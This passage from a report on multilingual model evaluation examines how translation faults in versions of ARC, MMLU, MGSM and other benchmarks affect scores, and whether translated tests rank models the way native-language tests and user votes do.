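Real translations contain similar faults. *Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) describes a Ukrainian version of WinoGrande in which a verb ending gives the answer away. One question asks whether a bed or a blanket escaped being ruined by wine, but the verb has a neuter ending, which fits only the Ukrainian word for bed. In Ukrainian translations of MMLU, "aquatic" became a word meaning watery, like soup, and the Roman numeral in "Only I" became the pronoun. The paper attributes such errors to translating questions and options separately.

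How much a set of faults costs a model depends on how well it would have done without them:

loss = d × (a − b)

Here d is the share of questions with a damaging fault, a is the accuracy the model would reach on those questions in a sound translation, and b is its accuracy on them as they stand. Bad translations lower the scores of strong models most. If 10% of the questions have faults so bad that a model can only guess, a model that would otherwise score 95% loses 7 points, while one that would score 30% loses half a point.

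### Human and machine translation in Finnish

The most direct test on ARC is in Finnish. Bijl de Vroe, Stampoulidis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Human and Machine Translations of Generative Language Model Evaluation Datasets*, ran seven models on two Finnish versions of the 1,172 Challenge test questions. DeepL produced one version, translating the answer options without the question, and a translation company produced the other. A native speaker who reviewed the company's first attempt found many poor translations. For example, "show respect for the environment" had become "take care of" the environment. The company then revised the whole set.

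The Poro and Viking models trained on both English and Finnish text, while the Ahma models trained only on Finnish. The software scored each answer option separately, and the models were given no solved examples. The table shows accuracy with and without length normalisation.

| Model | Human, normalised (%) | Machine, normalised (%) | English, normalised (%) | Human, raw (%) | Machine, raw (%) | English, raw (%) |
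|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poro 34B | 41.4 | 36.9 | 46.2 | 36.1 | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Poro 34B Chat | 39.7 | 39.1 | 48.5 | 37.6 | 37.4 | 45.2 |
| Viking 13B | 38.7 | 32.9 | 40.2 | 34.6 | 31.2 | 35.9 |
| Viking 7B | 36.3 | 32.6 | 36.6 | 30.8 | 30.1 | 34.0 |
| Ahma-7B | 35.8 | 32.7 | 27.5 | 30.2 | 27.6 | 24.8 |
| Ahma-3B | 32.4 | 30.7 | 25.5 | 27.8 | 27.0 | 19.5 |
| Ahma-3B Instruct | 32.3 | 31.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 | 25.9 | 22.0 |

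Every model scored higher on the human translation than on the machine translation, by an average of 3.0 points with length normalisation and 1.8 with the raw sum. Larger models beat smaller ones on both versions. With length normalisation, Viking 7B and Ahma-7B ranked in a different order on the two versions, but they were no more than half a point apart on either. Bijl de Vroe and colleagues conclude that machine translation is good enough for comparing Finnish models.

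The machine translation works less well for measuring the language gap. With length normalisation, the four models that could handle English scored an average of 7.5 points lower on the machine translation than in English, but only 3.9 points lower on the human one, so about half of their apparent gap came from the machine translation. With the raw sum, the gaps were 6.2 and 4.6 points, and the machine translation's share was about a quarter. The share for any single model is much less certain, because a score near 40% has a margin of error of 2.8 points.

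The researchers were surprised that base models and their chat versions ranked differently on the two translations. With length normalisation, both base models did better than their chat versions on the human translation and worse on the machine translation. This may be because chat training brings a model closer to translated language. Poro's developers had used the base model to translate English instructions into Finnish, then trained the chat model on those translations.

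But the reversal is probably not real. For Ahma-3B, it depends on leads of about one question on the human version and three or four on the machine version. Under the raw-sum rule, Poro's chat model is ahead on both versions, and Ahma's two models swap places in the opposite direction. The stronger finding is that Poro's chat model lost less than a point from machine translation under either rule, while its base model lost 4.5 or 2.0 points, depending on the rule.

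To see which faults mattered, Bijl de Vroe and colleagues looked for questions that a model got right in only one version. The right answer to one question is that the Moon is covered with many craters. DeepL translated this literally, while the human version is closer to "there are many craters on the Moon's surface". Poro's chat model gave the human wording a log-probability of −10.2 and the literal one −36.0, and chose the right option only in the human version. In a geology question, DeepL left the option "rift" in English.

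Other differences favoured the machine translation. The answer to a question about chameleons is "hunt for food". The human translator used the Finnish verb for predators, while DeepL, which hadn't seen the question, used the more common verb for human hunting. The chat model got the question right only with DeepL's verb, which is wrong for chameleons. In another question, the human translator wrote "lithospheric plates" and DeepL wrote "tectonic plates". Both are correct, but the model answered correctly only with "tectonic plates", the more familiar term. On these questions, the lower score on the human translation shows a gap in the model's Finnish that the machine translation hides.

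DeepL also mistranslated "period" in a question about why copper and gold react similarly, using the word for a length of time instead of the one for a row of the periodic table. The word appeared in a wrong answer option, since the two metals are in different rows, and the mistake may even have made that option easier to reject.

### DeepL against ChatGPT

Thellmann and colleagues compared their DeepL translations of ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU with Okapi's ChatGPT translations in ten European languages. They matched the questions across the two sets and recorded whether each model answered both versions correctly. All the models scored higher on the DeepL versions. The table combines the three tests.

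| | ChatGPT version right (%) | ChatGPT version wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepL version right | 38.1 | 11.8 |
| DeepL version wrong | 10.8 | 39.3 |

Overall, the models got 49.9% right with DeepL's translations and 48.9% with ChatGPT's. According to the paper's text, ChatGPT does better where the two disagree, but this misreads the table.

The scores differed by one point, but the result changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, on 22.6% of the questions. These changes mostly cancelled out. Some would occur even with two equally good translations, since a model that is unsure of an answer can switch after a small change in wording. Results were most consistent on ARC, with a correlation of 0.61 between the two versions, compared with 0.54 on the other two tests. Across the three tests, the correlation was lowest in Hungarian (0.44) and highest in Spanish (0.59).

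An overall score can therefore be fairly reliable even when the results on individual questions aren't. If a model seems to struggle with certain science topics on a Hungarian translation of ARC, part of the reason may be that the software translated those questions badly.

### An audit of the European versions

*Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (Thellmann, Stadler and Färber, 2026) checked the DeepL translations of ARC and four other tests in all 20 languages. It first used a program that rates each translation against its source from 0 to 1. ARC had the highest median ratings, 0.97 to 0.98, probably because its questions are short. HellaSwag, whose texts are about four times as long, had medians between 0.42 and 0.65. The program also rated DeepL's ARC translations above ChatGPT's in all ten languages that both covered, by 0.009 to 0.054.

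Then three language models marked the errors in each translation. The researchers counted an error only if at least two models marked one of the same kind. They called an error major if it impaired the meaning. In the table, accuracy errors change the meaning instead of just sounding unnatural. TruthfulQA is a test of common misconceptions.

| Test | Questions with accuracy errors, per 1,000 | Share of these that are major (%) | Questions without errors (%) |
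|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 90–250 | 73.9 | 72.6 |
| MMLU | 150–322 | 81.9 | 66.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 146–303 | 75.4 | 65.2 |
| GSM8K | 170–347 | 83.4 | 56.7 |
| HellaSwag | up to 744 | 87.6 | 19.3 |

The ranges in the second column cover the different languages. Germanic and Romance translations generally had fewer errors than Baltic ones. On ARC, about 96% of the errors that affected only style or fluency were minor.

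We can use these rates to estimate how much the errors might lower scores. If German is at the low end of ARC's range and Latvian at the high end, major accuracy errors would affect about 7% of the German questions and 18% of the Latvian ones. Llama 3.1 70B scored 80% in English. If its accuracy on every affected question fell to chance, it would lose about 4 points in German and 10 in Latvian. The reported gaps are 7 and 16 points. These estimates are high, because a model can often work out what a faulty question means.

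The error rates are uncertain. The three models that marked the errors may all miss the same kinds of mistakes or flag acceptable wording, and nobody checked their error marking on ARC against that of human translators.

The audit also found faults unrelated to wording. Only 109 of the 70,960 translated test questions had missing text, too few to matter. The solved examples in the prompt had a more serious problem. In English, they came from the same set (Easy or Challenge) as the question being tested, but in the translated versions nearly half (3,060 of 6,420) came from the wrong set. This makes scores with solved examples harder to compare between English and the other languages, though nobody has measured by how much.

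### What better automatic translation changes

Yukhymenko and colleagues tried to avoid such faults by translating each question together with its options. For ARC, a language model wrote several translations of each question and then combined their best features into one. The model was GPT-4o mini for Ukrainian and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the other languages.

They then tested four models on the new and older versions of the Challenge Set. Professional translators had helped make the older Bulgarian version, and the other older versions were machine translations. The table shows how many points each model gained from the new version.

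| Language | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 4.8 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Bulgarian | 3.1 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Slovak | 3.0 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Romanian | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

All 16 scores rose, by 2.35 points on average. Yukhymenko and colleagues take this as evidence that the new translations are better. But a higher score doesn't prove that, as the chameleon question shows. A translation written by a language model may use phrases that are easy for other language models to predict, which would raise scores if the software scored each option separately. The scores were between 36% and 54%, which suggests that it did.

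The Bulgarian results are the clearest reason not to assume that a higher score always means a better translation. The automatic translation gave higher scores than the professional one on ARC, but lower scores for all four models on WinoGrande and for three of the four on MMLU. On that assumption, the professionals would have translated ARC worse than the software did, but the other two tests better.

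Independent evidence suggests that the new Ukrainian translation of MMLU is better than an older one. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the two and preferred the new version on 8,750 questions and the old one on 2,016. The researchers did not report such a comparison for ARC, so the 2.35 points probably reflect both better translation and more predictable wording.

### Two Icelandic versions of ARC

People who know the language can find faults that automatic checks miss. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) reviews 12 Icelandic tests, including two versions of the ARC Challenge Set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated both. The company Miðeind uses one to rank models, and EuroEval, a European evaluation project, uses the other. Three specialists in Icelandic linguistics and language technology rated 112 questions from each version.

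| Version | Valid (%) | Flawed (%) | Severely flawed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miðeind | 55 | 38 | 7 |
| EuroEval | 20 | 43 | 37 |

The same model produced both versions, so the difference must come from how people used it or what they did with the output. Both versions contain serious mistakes. Miðeind's version replaced most personal names with Icelandic ones, which turned Louis Pasteur into Louis Guðmundsson in a question about his method for reducing bacteria in milk. It also translated "bi-flagellate" (having two whip-like tails) with a word that doesn't exist in Icelandic. EuroEval's version left that term in English and mistranslated "protist" in the same question. Another item in the published EuroEval data consists of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times, although EuroEval's software has a check that should exclude such items.

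These percentages don't directly measure how many questions a model will get wrong. The raters used "severely flawed" both for wrong answers and for obviously poor machine translation, which a model may still understand. They also knew which tests were machine translations, and their agreement on EuroEval's version was weak. Ingimundarson and colleagues did not measure how the flaws affected scores.

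The review also shows that involving human translators does not guarantee a good translation. The reading test Belebele is supposed to be the work of human experts, but in one Icelandic question the correct answer, the country Turkey, is translated as the word for the bird. The raters suspect that the translators used translation software. By contrast, they found no severely flawed questions in their sample from an Icelandic version of WinoGrande that people had translated and adapted.

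### A gap that almost disappeared

The largest measured effect comes from a mathematics benchmark, MGSM, not from ARC. MGSM has 250 school problems, which professional translators put into ten languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) re-examined it. GPT-5 solved 97.6% of the problems in English but only 80.0% in French, although French has plenty of training text.

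Part of the gap arose because the software that extracted the answers didn't recognise French number formats, such as 2.000 for two thousand. Fixing this reduced GPT-5's gap by 10.0 points, and correcting the questions reduced it by another 6.4, leaving 1.2 points, or three problems. So translation and wording caused a little over a third of the original gap, and answer extraction caused more than half.

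Some translation errors changed the problem completely. In one German version, the question became how many girls were in the Girl Scouts instead of how many were not. Other errors did little harm. When "Tuesday" was mistranslated as "Thursday", most models still inferred the intended meaning and solved the problem.

The table shows how far five models were behind their English score, in points, before and after both corrections.

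| Model | French, before | French, after | Swahili, before | Swahili, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.4 | −0.4 | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.6 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 8.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 13.2 | 2.0 | 22.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.2 | 4.0 | 13.2 | 12.0 |

The French gap nearly disappeared for all five models. In Swahili, most of the gap remained for the three smaller models, so it came mainly from their weaker Swahili rather than from the translation.

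Peter and colleagues' method probably exaggerates the effect of translation errors. They looked for faults mainly in questions that most of the strong models had missed, then revised them until models could solve them. They therefore found faults that lower scores but missed those that raise them. They also clarified 22 of the English problems, so not every correction was to a translation.

ARC answers are letters, so number formats don't matter, but extraction can fail in other ways. For example, a model answering in Ukrainian could write the Cyrillic letter А, which looks like the Latin A but is encoded as a different character.

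### How much translation can explain

In well-served European languages, replacing one translation with another has typically changed average scores by 1 to 4 points. Llama 3.1 70B's gap on the DeepL version of ARC was 4 points in Spanish and Italian and 13 in Finnish. Translation could therefore explain much of the gap in Spanish or Italian, but probably only a quarter to a half in Finnish. The share may be higher for the strongest current models. If a model can answer nearly every question in both languages, faulty questions will cause a large part of its remaining errors, as they did for GPT-5 in French.

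For lower-resource languages, how much of the gap comes from the translation depends on who translated the questions. Professional translators and reviewers produced the Uhura questions in six African languages, and o1-preview answered 92.4% of them correctly. If o1-preview could only guess at badly translated questions, it would still get a quarter of them right, so at most about 10% of the questions can be too badly translated for it to answer (7.6/0.75). That many faulty questions would lower Llama 3.1 8B's score by about 6 points, a tenth of its 57.6-point gap. They could account for up to 7 of GPT-4o's 17.9 points. These limits are approximate, because a weaker model may also fail on faulty questions that o1-preview can work out, but most of Llama's gap can't come from the translation.

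No such limit exists for unchecked machine translations into lower-resource languages, where translation software is weakest. In the Icelandic translations, a model that would score 90% on a sound version would lose about 5 points on Miðeind's and 24 on EuroEval's if it could only guess at the severely flawed questions. The real losses are probably much smaller, but a gap of 10 or 20 points on an unchecked translation could still come largely from flawed questions. One simple check is to run the strongest available model on the same questions. A high score would show that most of them are still answerable.

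## Can translated questions replace tests written in the language?

Even a perfect translation of ARC may test the wrong material. Clark and colleagues describe ARC's subject areas as science topics taught in US elementary and middle schools, so a perfect Swahili version would measure how well a model answers American school questions in Swahili. Whether it can replace a benchmark written in Swahili, such as a test that Swahili-speaking teachers wrote for their own pupils, depends on how much the two tests have in common.

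### Which ARC questions travel well?

Many ARC questions work just as well in translation. One Challenge question asks why a student's bicycle moves faster on a smooth road than on a rough one, and the answer, less friction, is the same in any country. The 211 TIMSS questions should also translate well, because examiners wrote them for pupils in many countries.

The question about gold production in Nevada works poorly outside the United States, since a pupil in Lagos, for example, has no reason to know the answer. Other questions test general science in an American setting. One is about giant redwoods, which grow wild mainly in California. An English speaker can guess from the name that a redwood is a tree, but that clue may disappear in translation. In the question about acorns and chipmunks, a translator could replace the chipmunks with squirrels without changing the answer.

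Some questions depend on classroom conventions. In one, a red-flowered plant (RR) is crossed with a white-flowered one (rr), and the options for the offspring's colour include all pink and all red. A capital letter usually marks the dominant form of a gene, which suggests the answer is all red. The Amharic script has no capitals, so a translator who replaced the Latin letters would remove the clue.

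Translators must decide whether to convert units of measurement. Suppose a question being translated into Finnish asks at what temperature water freezes, and the options are 0, 32, 100 and 212 degrees Fahrenheit. With the original units, the question tests whether a Finnish pupil knows an American scale. Converted to Celsius, the options become −18, 0, 38 and 100 degrees, and most Finnish pupils would find the question very easy. *PISA-Bench* (2025), which uses school questions with images, tells its translator to keep miles per hour, pounds and Fahrenheit so that the text still matches the image. *GAIA-v2-LILT* (2026), a set of tasks for AI agents, does the opposite. In a Korean task about returning bottles on a road trip, it converts the units and replaces the US highways and recycling scheme with Korean ones. This makes the task more natural for Korean users, but it is no longer the same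 task as in English.

Bayes and colleagues warn that the Easy Set leans towards American and European topics, which could put models at a disadvantage in African languages. This could also raise their scores, because a model trained mostly on English text may know more about mining in Nevada than in Nigeria, and it gets credit for that on a translated ARC. There appears to be no published count of how many ARC questions depend on local knowledge.

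### Translated MMLU against seven native tests

The most direct comparison of translated and native tests uses MMLU, not ARC. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 instruction-tuned models, from under 2 billion parameters to 70 billion or more. The models took native tests in five languages: Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. They also answered about 2,800 MMLU questions that DeepL had translated into each of these languages. Two of the native tests come from *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024), a collection of local exam questions.

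To compare the rankings, the researchers used Kendall's tau, which looks at every possible pair of models. Leaving aside ties, it is

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. With 29 models there are 406 pairs, so a tau of 0.89 means the two tests rank about 384 pairs in the same order. A tau of 0.51 means they agree on about 307.

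Two tests can agree because large, capable models do well on both. To check whether the translated score adds information, the researchers first predicted each model's native score from its size and its score on the Belebele reading test in the same language. They then added the translated MMLU score and measured how much more of the variation in native scores the prediction explained.

| Native test | Content | Local content (%) | Rank agreement (tau) | Extra variation explained (points) | Evidence of added information |
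|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish) | University entrance and health licensing exams | 14 | 0.89 | 12.8 | Robust |
| Exam-ET (Estonian) | School exams | 45 | 0.88 | 2.4 | Robust |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | Local exams | 69 | 0.87 | 7.6 | Robust |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian) | A public broadcaster's quizzes | 86 | 0.85 | 4.1 | Robust |
| DanishCitizenTest | Citizenship and residence tests | 95 | 0.82 | 0.9 | Marginal |
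| INCLUDE (Estonian) | Local exams | 17 | 0.72 | 5.9 | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts | Open questions about Swedish people and events | 98 | 0.51 | 3.5 | None |

"Local content" is the share of questions that GPT-5.2 labelled as culturally sensitive. GPT-5.2's labels matched the majority of three human annotators on 90.6% of a sample of 500. "Robust" means that the translated score clearly improved the prediction, and still did when the researchers left out any one of the 17 model families. The Danish result failed this check when they left out any one of the Llama, Qwen or Cohere families.

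How much extra variation a translated test explains depends partly on how much was left to explain. For the Estonian school exams, size and reading ability already accounted for 95.4% of the variation, so the 2.4 points that translated MMLU added are about half of the remainder. When the researchers also controlled for each model's English MMLU score, the translated score still added information in six of the seven pairings, so it does more than repeat the English result.

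Thellmann and colleagues conclude that a translated test works best when its content overlaps with that of the native test. The share of local content is by itself a poor predictor of how closely the two tests agree. The Norwegian quizzes are 86% local, yet their model rankings matched those from translated MMLU almost as closely as the Swedish exams' rankings did. The Estonian part of INCLUDE has little local content but much lower agreement, possibly because it has only 224 questions. A score near 50% on it has a margin of error of about 6.5 points, enough to reorder many models.

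SwedishFacts has the lowest agreement, but it is the only test without answer options. A model that has only partly learned a fact can eliminate options in the Danish citizenship test, but it has to produce the answer itself in SwedishFacts. The two tests have similar shares of local content but very different rank agreement (0.82 for the Danish test and 0.51 for SwedishFacts), so local content alone probably doesn't explain the low agreement for SwedishFacts. The open format may be responsible, or the Swedish facts may be more obscure. Thellmann and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate these explanations.

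### How far this applies to ARC

Translated ARC would probably rank models much as science exams written in the language do, because schools in Estonia, for example, also teach friction and photosynthesis. It should be no better than MMLU at predicting how models rank on citizenship tests, since MMLU includes history, law and politics.

The few questions like the one about Nevada probably don't affect rankings much. Thellmann and colleagues ranked the models separately on the culturally sensitive and the neutral questions in translated MMLU, and the two rankings agreed closely (tau between 0.91 and 0.94).

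However, models that range from under 2 billion parameters to over 70 billion are much easier to rank than several leading models that all score above 90%. Even in this study, translated MMLU shared only three of its top five models with each of three native tests: the Danish test, SwedishFacts and the Estonian part of INCLUDE. Agreement on rankings also doesn't make the scores interchangeable. A model that scores 80% on translated ARC might get 60% or 95% on an Estonian science exam, depending on how hard the exam is.

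Translation software also handles the five languages fairly well, so the results may not hold for languages such as Yoruba, where translations are worse and models are weaker.

### Do translated scores match what users prefer?

Researchers have also compared translated tests with people's preferences. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's Elo rating, a type of score borrowed from chess, and researchers can calculate separate ratings for each language.

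Thellmann and colleagues' 2024 study of European languages compared these ratings with translated ARC scores for 17 models. The correlation was 0.868 in Polish, 0.815 in German, 0.779 in Portuguese and 0.600 in Czech. With so few models, the 95% intervals are wide, about 0.66 to 0.95 for Polish and 0.17 to 0.84 for Czech, so the difference between the two may be due to chance.

*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with 30 models in Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Russian. The table shows the lowest and highest rank correlations with users' votes.

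| Test | Ability tested | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | Mathematics | 0.711 | 0.855 |
| ARC | Science questions | 0.735 | 0.818 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a continuation | 0.684 | 0.811 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding misconceptions | 0.547 | 0.773 |
| XNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.233 | 0.588 |
| MMLU | Exam knowledge | 0.303 | 0.473 |
| XQuAD | Finding answers in a passage | 0.110 | 0.301 |

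Wu and colleagues suggest that ARC and MGSM do well because reasoning depends little on the language and suffers less from poor translation. They also tested CMMLU, a set of exam questions written in Chinese. Its scores correlated at 0.682 with Chinese users' votes, compared with 0.473 for a machine translation of MMLU and 0.487 for a version with human translations. They take this as evidence that tests written in the language are crucial.

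But translated ARC reached 0.818 in Chinese, higher than the native test. A test's content may therefore matter at least as much as where it was written, and the case for native tests here rests on a single test in one language. The correlations also vary a lot between studies. For translated MMLU in French, Wu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.398, while Thellmann and colleagues found 0.804 with different models and a different translation.

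Neither result shows that translated ARC measures what Polish or Chinese users need. Some models are better at almost everything, and this can produce a high correlation between two tests that have nothing else in common. Suppose general ability correlates at 0.9 with both ARC scores and users' votes. If nothing else connects them, ARC scores and votes will still correlate at 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9), about the figure for German. An evaluator could check for this by comparing Polish votes with English ARC scores. If the correlation were as high as with Polish ARC scores, the translation would add nothing to the prediction.

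Votes are also an odd standard for judging a science test. In the samples of user prompts that Wu and colleagues analysed, 30% to 45% asked for help with writing.

### The same questions or local knowledge?

The main advantage of a translated test is that every language gets the same questions. If a model scores 95% on ARC in English and 75% in Hausa, and the translation is sound, harder science can't explain the gap. An evaluator can also find the questions that the model answered correctly only in English.

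Scores on tests written in each language are harder to compare across languages. INCLUDE contains 197,243 questions from 1,926 exams in 44 languages and 52 countries, including school exams, professional certificates and driving tests. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of subjects and the difficulty vary between languages, so a lower score in Greek than in Spanish may just reflect harder Greek exams. They classified only 34.4% of the questions as independent of region, and these included some of the hardest, because many were about mathematics or chemistry.

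INCLUDE can reveal gaps that translations of ARC, an American science exam, can't. GPT-4o averaged 71.3% in Greek but 54.1% on Greek medical licence questions. It also did better on general history than on regional history in every language with both kinds of exam except Telugu.

The newer *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It collected over 220,000 questions in 91 languages from local exams instead of American ones, and used GPT-5.5 to translate them into English, so a model can answer the same question in both languages. GPT-5.5 also sorted the questions by the knowledge they need. The table compares questions with the same answer everywhere, such as those about physics, with questions about knowledge found mainly in local sources, such as traditional instruments.

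| Model | Same answer everywhere, original (%) | Same answer everywhere, English (%) | Local sources, original (%) | Local sources, English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 76.0 | 72.5 | 63.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 76.0 | 67.0 | 60.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.9 | 72.1 | 57.0 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.7 | 66.8 | 45.3 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.5 | 53.8 | 29.5 | 35.4 |

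The questions whose answers are the same everywhere are the most similar to ARC. On these, the Llama models did much better in English, as they do on translated ARC. Gemini 3.5 Flash did 5.6 points better in the original languages, which local knowledge can't explain. The English translations may contain mistakes, since not all of them were checked, or the model may have seen some of the original exams in training. If mistakes are the reason, translating questions can lower a strong model's score even when the translation is into English.

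For questions that rely on local sources, Gemini's advantage in the original language grew to 11.9 points. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may recall a local fact more easily in the language people usually use to write about it. But names of local dishes and instruments are hard to translate, so poor English translations may explain part of the increase.

### Few languages have a choice

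Uppadhyay and colleagues audited 51 multilingual benchmarks and counted 242 datasets in 219 languages. Counting each dataset once for every language it covers, they found that 56% of the material was translated from English, 36% was native and 8% was partly adapted. Wu and colleagues counted each benchmark once and found that 61.4% of the benchmarks in their survey were not translations. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because a test translated into 30 languages counts 30 times in the audit.

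Uppadhyay and colleagues describe a trade-off between breadth and validity. Translation lets a small team cover dozens of languages, while the benchmarks with the most local content usually cover only a few. The share of tests originally written in the language is highest in sub-Saharan Africa, where local researchers have built them from scratch. Europe and East Asia rely most on translation.

Many languages have few tests, whether translated or written in the language. The ten best-resourced languages typically have tests in 14 task categories, while the 160 languages with the fewest resources usually have tests in one to three, often just translation or sentiment. Developers also rarely use the native tests that exist. Of the 23 model releases in the audit, about a third included no multilingual results, and hardly any included results on native tests such as AfroBench, for African languages,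 or MILU, for Indian languages.
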